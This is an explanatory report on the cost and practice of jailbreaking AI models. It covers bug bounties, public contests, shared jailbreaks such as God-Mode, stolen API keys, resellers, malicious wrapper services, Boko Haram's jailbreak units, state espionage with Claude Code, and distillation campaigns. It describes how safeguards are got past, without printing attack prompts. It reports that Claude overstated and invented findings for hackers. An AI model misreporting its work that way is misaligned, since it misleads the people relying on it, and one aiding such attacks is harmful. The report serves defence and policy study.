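FAR.AI's prices don't measure how useful the answers are, because Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. They also did not measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. They judged the answers using checklists drawn from the output of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. An answer from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore pass, and count towards a universal jailbreak, even if the adversary could have got everything in it from DeepSeek's model.

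## What can people with almost no compute do?

FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks depended on software that could assemble, send and grade thousands of attempts, but many people who jailbreak models have only a laptop, an account and some free time. The best evidence of what they can achieve comes from public contests and from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its products.

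### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

Anthropic first offered a bounty for breaking its Constitutional Classifiers in 2024, through HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other organisations. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, ranging from university professors and professional red-teamers to newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The early prototype guarded the model, and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

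Participants submitted 113 reports, but none succeeded. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five. Many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the automated grading rather than the classifiers, so even these results may overstate the attackers' success.

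One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a deployment error. The system had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but a real adversary could have exploited it.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour.

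In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get its model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers withstood the attempts for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

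Participants in the first bounty found no universal jailbreaks in the prototype, which is weak evidence that it was harder to break than the system in the public challenge. At the public challenge's hourly rate, they would have found 1.3 on average, with a 28% chance of finding none.

Anthropic kept running bounties as it redesigned the classifiers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of them guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000. The table combines these programmes with Cunningham and colleagues' results for the four later designs, each tested with eight questions.

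| System | Recorded effort | Top reward | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 4,720 hours | $15,000 | 0 |
| Public challenge | 3,700 hours | $20,000 | 1 |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 queries | $25,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | at least $25,000 | 1 |
| Two stages, both language models | 569,000 queries | $35,000 | 0 |
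| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 queries (1,736 hours) | $35,000 | 0 |

The zeros depend partly on Anthropic's strict definition of a universal jailbreak, which had to answer every question in the set. During the public challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. FAR.AI's threshold is 75%, which six answers out of eight would meet. Cunningham and colleagues also counted jailbreaks that answered at least six questions and found 13, 2, 5 and 1 for the four later designs, so participants broke all four by that measure.

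The successful attackers did not need long. The four universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only serious vulnerability in the final design took 30 hours to find, which is less than a working week and within the several days that RAND allows for an amateur attempt in its lowest tier.

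However, participants spent a combined 1,736 hours to produce that one 30-hour success, and a participant picked at random would probably have failed. An individual adversary therefore has poor odds against the best of these systems, but a developer with many millions of users has to assume that a few of those users are as skilled as the winners.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology since July 2025, starting with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks, which is closer to what a real adversary would do. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms two months later.

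OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 reward. It covered the model only in OpenAI's desktop coding application. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

These announcements contain no figures for participants, hours or jailbreaks found. Participants can't supply them either, because they have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the 2025 bounties covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. The OpenAI bounties therefore show what the company was willing to pay but, unlike Anthropic's, provide almost no evidence about how hard its models are to break.

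OpenAI offers much more for security flaws in its software, such as ChatGPT and the interface that business customers use. It raised the top bounty for these to $172,000 in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but that programme doesn't reward getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, which pays up to $7,500 according to Quinn, but it explicitly excluded jailbreaks when it launched that bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). A finder who wants to be paid for a jailbreak has to get into the private biology programme.

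OpenAI spends far more on automated searches than on any one of these prizes. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-hours to look for universal jailbreaks. An A100 does about a third as much work per hour as an H100, so at $2 per H100-hour the search cost roughly $440,000, nearly nine times as much as a $50,000 prize.

### Contests and the people who win them

Public contests attract a wider range of people. In September 2024, Gray Swan launched its Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models. The most successful participant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Participants in the first contest could break some Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants usually managed it within about a day, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches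 its red teaming contest*.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people willing and able to do this work has since shrunk. Models are harder to break, and the tests increasingly involve agents, which are AI systems that browse the web and take actions for a user. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people interested. He also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

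In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far. The AI developers Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes. The contest was about prompt injection, in which the attacker wants to hijack somebody else's agent rather than get forbidden help from it, so the prize money doesn't show how much a jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks is worth.

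Only four of the 339 participants in Anthropic's public challenge got past the last question. Even among people who choose to enter, a few talented ones can get much further than the rest, so the number of hobbyists is a poor measure of the threat.

How these people compare with automated attacks depends on the task. OpenAI's GPT-Red easily outperformed human red-teamers at prompt injection, but FAR.AI's expert found far more universal jailbreaks than random search did in the two weaker models. Human and automated attacks are also becoming harder to separate. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks, and the experts who later broke the two-stage classifiers outside the bounty used automated tools. A hobbyist with a chatbot subscription owns almost no compute but can use some of the model developer's.

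### Sharing and patching

Most people who use a jailbreak do not have to find one. If a jailbreak takes *H* hours to find and *U* people use it, the effort per user is

effort per user = *H* ÷ *U*

If a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and reaches a thousand people, that is less than two minutes of work per person.

Sharma and colleagues give two examples of universal jailbreaks that circulated in this way, "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode". God-Mode came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. When Anthropic ran its first bounty, God-Mode still worked on models without classifiers, but none of the successful attacks on the prototype used it. A famous jailbreak may therefore remain useful against weakly defended models after it has stopped working on better-defended ones.

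Pliny claimed to have found another universal jailbreak in July 2026 but withheld it, so other people could neither copy it nor check the claim.

Publishing a jailbreak also reveals it to the developer, and someone is likely to report it sooner if it spreads widely. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests the model again. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people find on social media and forums.

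This matters most to an adversary with a long project. Suppose the project takes 60 days and each jailbreak lasts a week before the developer patches it. The adversary needs nine jailbreaks, which at 30 hours each would take 270 hours to find. An adversary who can only copy other people's work needs someone to publish a new one every week. But a jailbreak kept secret could last the whole 60 days if the developer's monitoring doesn't detect it. Shared jailbreaks are therefore best suited to curious people with a few questions, and a capable adversary with a serious plan has good reason not to share.

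A patch may also block only the exact version of a jailbreak that somebody reported, in which case a small change could make the jailbreak work again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even then, a patch protects only one developer's models, and the same jailbreak may keep working elsewhere until other developers hear of it.

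Anthropic has tried to account for sharing in a draft 0-to-4 scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. One part of the score measures how easily an adversary could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum for this part, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Another part measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak's score can therefore rise when someone posts it online, even if the model has not changed.

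### From bounties to real adversaries

Bounty participants have several advantages over real adversaries. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Someone who wanted to make a weapon could test the answer only by trying to follow it, which is much slower and harder. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses as they appeared. In the first bounty, it described the system's design to participants and let them revise their reports after feedback.

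Other features of bounties make the threat look smaller than it is. Anthropic chose participants for the first bounty partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible but excludes the people it is worried about. Participants could claim their reward once the answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to seek more detailed answers. Competing for a prize also discourages people from sharing ideas as they might on a forum.

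The rules put off some capable people too. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, reactions were mostly critical on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One interested user wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* takes these reactions as a sign that skilled red-teamers may already be staying away. A few comments can't show how many are, but the effect is plausible because independent researchers build their reputations by publishing.

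A developer sets a reward to attract testers, so the amount doesn't necessarily reflect the cost of breaking a model and may have little relation to what a jailbreak is worth to anyone else. Even if Anthropic had paid its full $35,000 for the one serious vulnerability in its final design, the participants as a group would have earned only about $20 per hour, although the person who found it in 30 hours would have earned more than $1,100 per hour. The reward therefore mainly attracts people who expect to do much better than average.

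The value of a jailbreak to a malicious buyer would depend on what it unlocks and how long it will keep working. The buyer might pay extra for one that nobody has reported. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on a black market. The price of such a sale is distinct from what criminals charge each other for services, and bounties do not measure either.

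The rising rewards also don't prove that models have become harder to break. OpenAI may have doubled its reward because universal jailbreaks had become rarer, because their consequences had become more serious, or because fewer good testers were available.

A developer learns more from a bounty when somebody breaks the system than when nobody does. Once somebody has broken it in 30 hours without special hardware, the developer knows that people can do so. If nobody breaks it, the right person may not have applied, or may have found a jailbreak and decided not to report it. Malicious users have no reason to report theirs.

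### Reporting a jailbreak

Some people who want to report a jailbreak have no good way to do so. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for a model from SpaceXAI, then called xAI. He sent the company screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any bug bounties they run.

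Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let them describe the method that produced a harmful answer. Google argues that a bounty is unsuitable because fixing such problems takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. Even when a fix is slow, the developer needs to know about the weakness.

Legal risk may also discourage developers from asking for reports. A written record that a company knew of a dangerous flaw could help someone who later sued it for negligence. Researchers face legal risks too, because looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use, and the usual promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

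OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for biology jailbreaks, but on restrictive terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is open all year and gives accepted participants free access to a test version of the company's latest model. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic alone decides how serious a report is, and participants may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes OpenAI for not revealing which reports its public safety bounty has accepted or why.

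Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works, since publishing it could help someone build a weapon. Secrecy is harder to justify once the developer has fixed the problem. An NDA may also leave a researcher unsure whether they can warn another developer whose models have the same weakness.

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 has much more open terms. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, which is the main drawback. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open here because of outside pressure after the US government intervened over Fable 5's cyber capabilities, not because the risk was greater. Another possible reason for the difference is that a leaked biology jailbreak could do harm that no later patch would undo.

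They want developers to make four changes now:

- limit NDAs to harmful answers and full prompts, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers
- publish the criteria for judging severity, ideally with an independent appeal
- accept reports all year, for cyberattacks as well as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- routinely share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another

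One longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would grade it, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments, and keep it confidential for a limited time while the developers worked on a fix. The researcher could then publish the work and collect a reward from a fund financed by the developers. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT centre, though developers don't have to respond to them.

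A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models in one place, which would make it an obvious target for spies and criminals. It would need experts who could judge dangerous answers without spreading them. It would also need firm guarantees of independence, because the developers would be paying for an organisation whose findings might embarrass them.

The proposal also includes publishing how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how serious the jailbreaks are, and how long developers take to fix them. The time developers take would be especially useful to know, because it limits how long an adversary can rely on a jailbreak that someone else has shared.

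## How do criminal and extremist groups get access?

Criminal and extremist groups need access to a model before they can use a jailbreak. Hobbyists normally use their own accounts, but these groups also steal access, buy it from resellers, or subscribe to services that jailbreak models for them. Few of them need much hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and freely available tools.

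### Ordinary accounts

The easiest way to get access is to sign up like anyone else. Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, told DW that they had seen extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that some hackers run to register accounts in bulk, use up their free trials and move on to new ones.

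The best-documented extremist case is Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the group used American and Chinese chatbots throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025, for purposes including building bombs and planning attacks.

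Former members said that foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State visited one faction's camps, handed out laptops and taught selected commanders to jailbreak the models. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Other jihadist contacts trained a rival faction. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions then set up specialist units that managed paid accounts on several platforms, answered commanders' questions and trained them. Juelich thinks this knowledge spreads between armed groups along the same routes that weapons skills long have.

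These units had almost no compute. In Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, a former commander described one as 23 people in a solar-powered room. But members could ask their trainers for help when a model refused a request, and when a platform blocked an account, they moved to another. Lower-ranking fighters generally had to pass their questions up to the unit, so a few trained people could serve a whole faction.

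If one model refuses a request, a group could also try a different company's model. In tests by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. If refusals were independent, three models would all refuse the same request only 19% of the time (0.57³). The true figure is probably higher because models tend to refuse the same things. Even when a model does answer, the answer may not be useful.

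The interviews are strong evidence that organised groups got past the safeguards of the time, but weaker evidence about today's safeguards. Most of the reported use was in 2024, before developers introduced the classifiers that now protect models such as Fable 5. AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then, but the study did not test whether the same methods still work.

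### Stolen keys

Business customers connect their software to a model with a key, a kind of password that the software sends with every request. Anyone who gets the key can use the model at the customer's expense.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group the company calls Storm-2139 sold unauthorized access to AI services. Its members collected customера credentials that had leaked onto public websites, used them to enter accounts with AI services, and altered what those services would produce. Some members built tools for doing this, and others sold access to the tools, often in several price tiers. Buyers used them mainly to make sexual images of celebrities and other people without consent. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and later named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

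The size of the network is uncertain. Someone claimed in an email to Microsoft's lawyers that one of the network's servers had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft says that several of the emails its lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

Security researchers call the theft of model access "LLMjacking". The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, after finding intruders using a customer's stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude. According to Malware News' *LLMjacking*, Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

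Thieves often pool stolen keys behind a proxy, a server that passes on customers' requests and hides which key each one uses. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* found one proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. Information Security Buzz reported that a proxy processed more than 2 billion tokens, worth nearly $50,000, in four and a half days. About $39,000 of that was for Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most expensive models available.

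In less than a week, the proxy's users ran up a bill five times the entire budget of a lone professional in RAND's second tier. At that rate, a month of use would cost about $330,000. A seller charging $30 would need about 11,000 customers to cover that, but could profit with a handful because someone else was paying.

By early 2026, this trade had a division of labour. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe how one set of machines searched the internet for unprotected AI servers, another checked which ones worked, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers' models at discounts of 40% to 60%. Decoy servers set up by their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks. That number shows persistent interest but doesn't measure successful thefts. By late January, most of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed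 to be looking for ways into companies' internal systems.

A hijacked account helps an adversary more by hiding who is using it than by lowering the price. The requests come from an account with an honest owner and perhaps years of ordinary use, so a developer has less reason to suspect them. The discount is a modest gain, since a $1,000 budget would buy between about $1,700 and $2,500 worth of queries. Morin (2026) points out in *LLMjacking* that the buyer no longer needs any technical skill.

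### Resellers

Other sellers operate more openly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market of "shadow APIs", which offer discounted access to leading models without the developers' regional restrictions. Developers' terms prohibit this resale. Much of the demand probably comes from people with no harmful purpose, such as students and researchers who can't afford the official price or live in a country the developer doesn't serve.

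Buying access takes little money or effort. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 20 services that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and ten charged less than the official price. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers mainly chose services that accept individual customers and require a deposit of no more than $15, but it shows that such services are easy to find.

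Buyers may not get what they paid for. In the first round of tests, seven of the ten cheaper services gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the other ten. The gap between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and some of the differing answers could come from a changed setting or instruction rather than a substituted model. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At Fable 5's launch prices, an extra 60,000 tokens would add 60 cents to an exchange that should cost six cents.

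An adversary who develops a jailbreak through a reseller may be testing it on the wrong model. The reseller can also read and keep everything its customers send, which is a serious risk for anyone planning a crime. But the adversary gains some anonymity, because a developer that sees only the reseller's account can't easily link one customer's requests over several weeks.

### Services that wrap another company's model

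A criminal who doesn't want to jailbreak a model can pay for one that someone else has prepared. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services. They obtained working copies of nine and investigated which models they used. The table shows some of the services, with prices from 2023.

| Service | Price | Model behind it |
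|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 per month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| XXXGPT | $90 per month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | probably a version of Llama 2 without safeguards |
| WormGPT | €109 per month | not known |

At least four of the six were OpenAI models under new names, which left them dependent on OpenAI. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and a third service, DarkGPT, stopped working when OpenAI retired its two Davinci models in January 2024.

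FreedomGPT probably relied on an open-weight model, which no developer can switch off. Removing the safeguards from such a model is cheap, and in this case somebody had already published a version without them. Running the model is even cheaper. At the rates used earlier, a short reply from a model with 8 billion parameters costs less than a thousandth of a cent to compute, while FreedomGPT charged ten cents per message. Even if its computers ran at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, customers were paying for convenience, at more than a thousand times the cost of the compute.

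Lin and colleagues also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. Three quarters of the malicious chatbots were still available several months after the researchers reported them to the sites.

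WormGPT is the only one of these businesses with a documented income. Lin and colleagues used its cryptocurrency addresses to trace 84 payments, worth $28,325, made over about eight weeks in 2023. Some of that money may have come from fraud, since the researchers paid for WormGPT and never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

### What is a jailbreak worth to a criminal?

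Most of the people selling access wanted money. Their customers' motives are harder to establish, because a stolen key is little evidence of what its user wanted. Storm-2139's customers wanted sexual images. Lin and colleagues found that 93% of the malicious chatbots they examined could produce malicious code and 42% could produce phishing emails, which suggests that the customers were fraudsters and hackers. Boko Haram wanted to fight more effectively. Some of its former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group is only known to have used AI for conventional ones.

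A criminal who expects a profit can treat a jailbreak as a business expense. FAR.AI estimated that a first universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would cost $206 on Grok 4.5 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. WormGPT's eight weeks of income would have paid for 48 jailbreaks at the Gemini price, but only one at $14,200, FAR.AI's lower estimate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Total income overstates what a jailbreak is worth to a fraudster, though, because the fraudster could have made some of that money without AI. The jailbreak is worth buying only if the extra profit exceeds its cost. If it only saves time, and the criminal values an hour at $50, a $581 jailbreak pays for itself after about 12 hours of saved work and a $14,200 one after 284 hours. That is about seven weeks of full-time work for one person, but only about 28 hours each for a group of ten.

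A high price could therefore deter individuals but not well-organised extortion groups. It could also lead attackers to use other tools, since nobody has reason to spend $14,200 on a jailbreak if a weaker model or a $90 subscription works almost as well. Strong safeguards therefore matter most for tasks that only the best models can do.

Price is a poor deterrent against extremists. They don't expect a financial return, and an outside sponsor may pay for their subscriptions, as the Islamic State did for one Boko Haram faction. Their main constraints are probably a lack of expertise and the risk of exposure.

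### Speed or new abilities?

Companies that track hackers mostly describe AI as a way to do familiar work faster. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving them and writing malicious software. In May, it reported that malicious users, like other users, most often ask models for help with research and troubleshooting, and that propagandists had not gained any breakthrough capability.

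In one important exception, Google found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and turn it into an attack, the first such case it had identified. The evidence was the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Finding an unknown flaw is much closer to a new ability than writing a phishing email faster, although nobody can tell whether these criminals could have found it without help.

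The Boko Haram interviews are also ambiguous. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich says in Small Wars Journal (2026) that they saw it as a way to plan faster and more accurately. She did not measure the improvement or claim that any attacks would have been impossible without AI. Former members may also credit AI with gains that came from experience, new equipment or the training itself.

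A more basic limitation of providers' reports is that they cover only the misuse somebody caught. Google can see what people do with Gemini but not with a competitor's model or one running on their own computers. It does not believe the criminals with the unknown flaw used Gemini, so a report based only on Gemini accounts would have missed them. Careless users are probably easier to catch than careful ones, which would make misuse look less sophisticated than it is. Pillar Security and Sysdig, on the other hand, sell protection against the thefts they describe, so they have a commercial reason to stress them.

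### Account bans and minimum deposits

Resellers also weaken account bans. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic had stopped people and organisations based in China from creating accounts, "but everyone I know in China has a Claude account."

Checking every customer's identity would burden honest users and require developers to store a lot of personal information. The minimum deposit that Gleave suggests would avoid both problems.

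If the deposit is credit that the customer can spend on queries, its effect depends on how quickly the developer notices misuse. Suppose the deposit is $20 and an adversary's requests cost six cents each. If the developer closes the account after 100 requests, the adversary has used $6 of the credit and loses the other $14, so each request has cost 20 cents. If the developer takes more than 333 requests to notice, the adversary has spent the whole deposit on queries and loses nothing. An honest customer who keeps using the service also loses nothing, but a deposit would shut out people who can afford only a free account.

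Deposits would probably work best against the automated sign-ups that Google describes, because those depend on accounts being free or nearly free. They would do less against a funded group. If a unit like Boko Haram's lost an account every week, $20 deposits would cost it about $1,000 a year. A reseller could spread the loss among its customers, since $20 split among 1,000 of them is two cents each. To make resellers screen their customers, a developer would have to demand a much larger deposit from them or hold them responsible for what those customers do.

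Requiring a deposit doesn't prevent the use of stolen keys, because the victim has already paid it. Microsoft targeted the sellers instead. A court allowed it to seize a website that Storm-2139 depended on, and members of the group began to turn on one another. Microsoft considers this a powerful deterrent, but within about a year Cohen and Fogel had found the marketplace selling access to more than 30 providers. It was still running when they published their research.

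Closing a stolen account also cuts off the victim, who may run a business on it. The victim can often notice the theft first, because the bill rises suddenly. Morin advises companies to treat an unexplained jump in AI spending as a possible break-in and to replace their keys more often, which would give a thief less time to sell them.

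## Why would a state attack someone else's model?

Criminals steal or rent access to leading models because they can't build their own, but some states can. A government that trains a capable model, or downloads one and runs it in its own data centres, can remove the safeguards itself, so it needs no jailbreak for any task that model can do. No foreign company can see its requests or close its accounts. Yet hackers whom Anthropic links to the Chinese and Russian states have used Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in either country.

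### Reasons to use a foreign model

A foreign model may be better than anything the state has. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests how much a lead can matter.

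For easier work, a state probably uses someone else's model because it is convenient. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking media coordinator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write radio scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents for a propaganda operation directed by the Russian state. Many downloadable models could have done most of this work. Claude refused to help name real people as militants, and the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

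A state may also want deniability, since spies are harder to pick out when they use the same service as criminals and students. Anthropic warns that it is no longer possible to tell who is behind an operation from its sophistication. One espionage group targeted about fifty organisations and kept Claude searching for unknown software flaws around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and Anthropic stops short of saying that the Chinese government ran the group.

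But the developer of a foreign model also keeps records of its use and may share them with a rival government. Anthropic's investigators could see the hackers' targets, their tools and, in one case, an operator's online nickname. A careful agency would keep its most sensitive work on its own hardware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly notes of Anthropic's data that more sophisticated groups may choose other providers or open models to avoid monitoring. The documented cases therefore probably leave out most of a state's secret work.

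Finally, a state may want a copy of the model, so that it no longer depends on a service that can cut it off.

### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

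Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People did the rest, mostly choosing targets and approving the most consequential steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If people did 10–20% of the work, a team of ten could do as much as 50 to 100 people working without AI. RAND assumes 100 people for a tier 4 operation, the standard kind run by a leading state institution. A group the size of a tier 3 criminal gang could therefore come close to matching its labour.

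The real gain was probably smaller. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. They also relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. Claude seems to have saved them a lot of labour without giving them methods a skilled team lacked, which fits the productivity gains Google reported among hackers using Gemini.

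A second espionage group, active in 2026, appears to be Russian. Anthropic considers its identification of the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Its victims included at least two drone component manufacturers. People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows, though Anthropic gives no percentage for the human share of the work.

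Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and points to their stronger safeguards. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards deter states, because Fable 5 launched in June and was unavailable for part of the summer, and Mythos is open only to vetted customers.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of secretly doing it to Claude through fraudulent accounts.

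In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns it reported in September were much larger. The daily averages below are each total divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
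|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign seems to have grown after Anthropic first measured it. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. By that count, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June, an average of more than 2 million a day. Some of the increase may be traffic that Anthropic had not yet traced to Alibaba in June.

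UK AISI's automated jailbreak took 660,000 queries, which might have used up 3,300 ordinary accounts. That would stop most hobbyists, but according to Anthropic, Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool alone and at its peak sent 660,000 queries about every five hours. Another company tried more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

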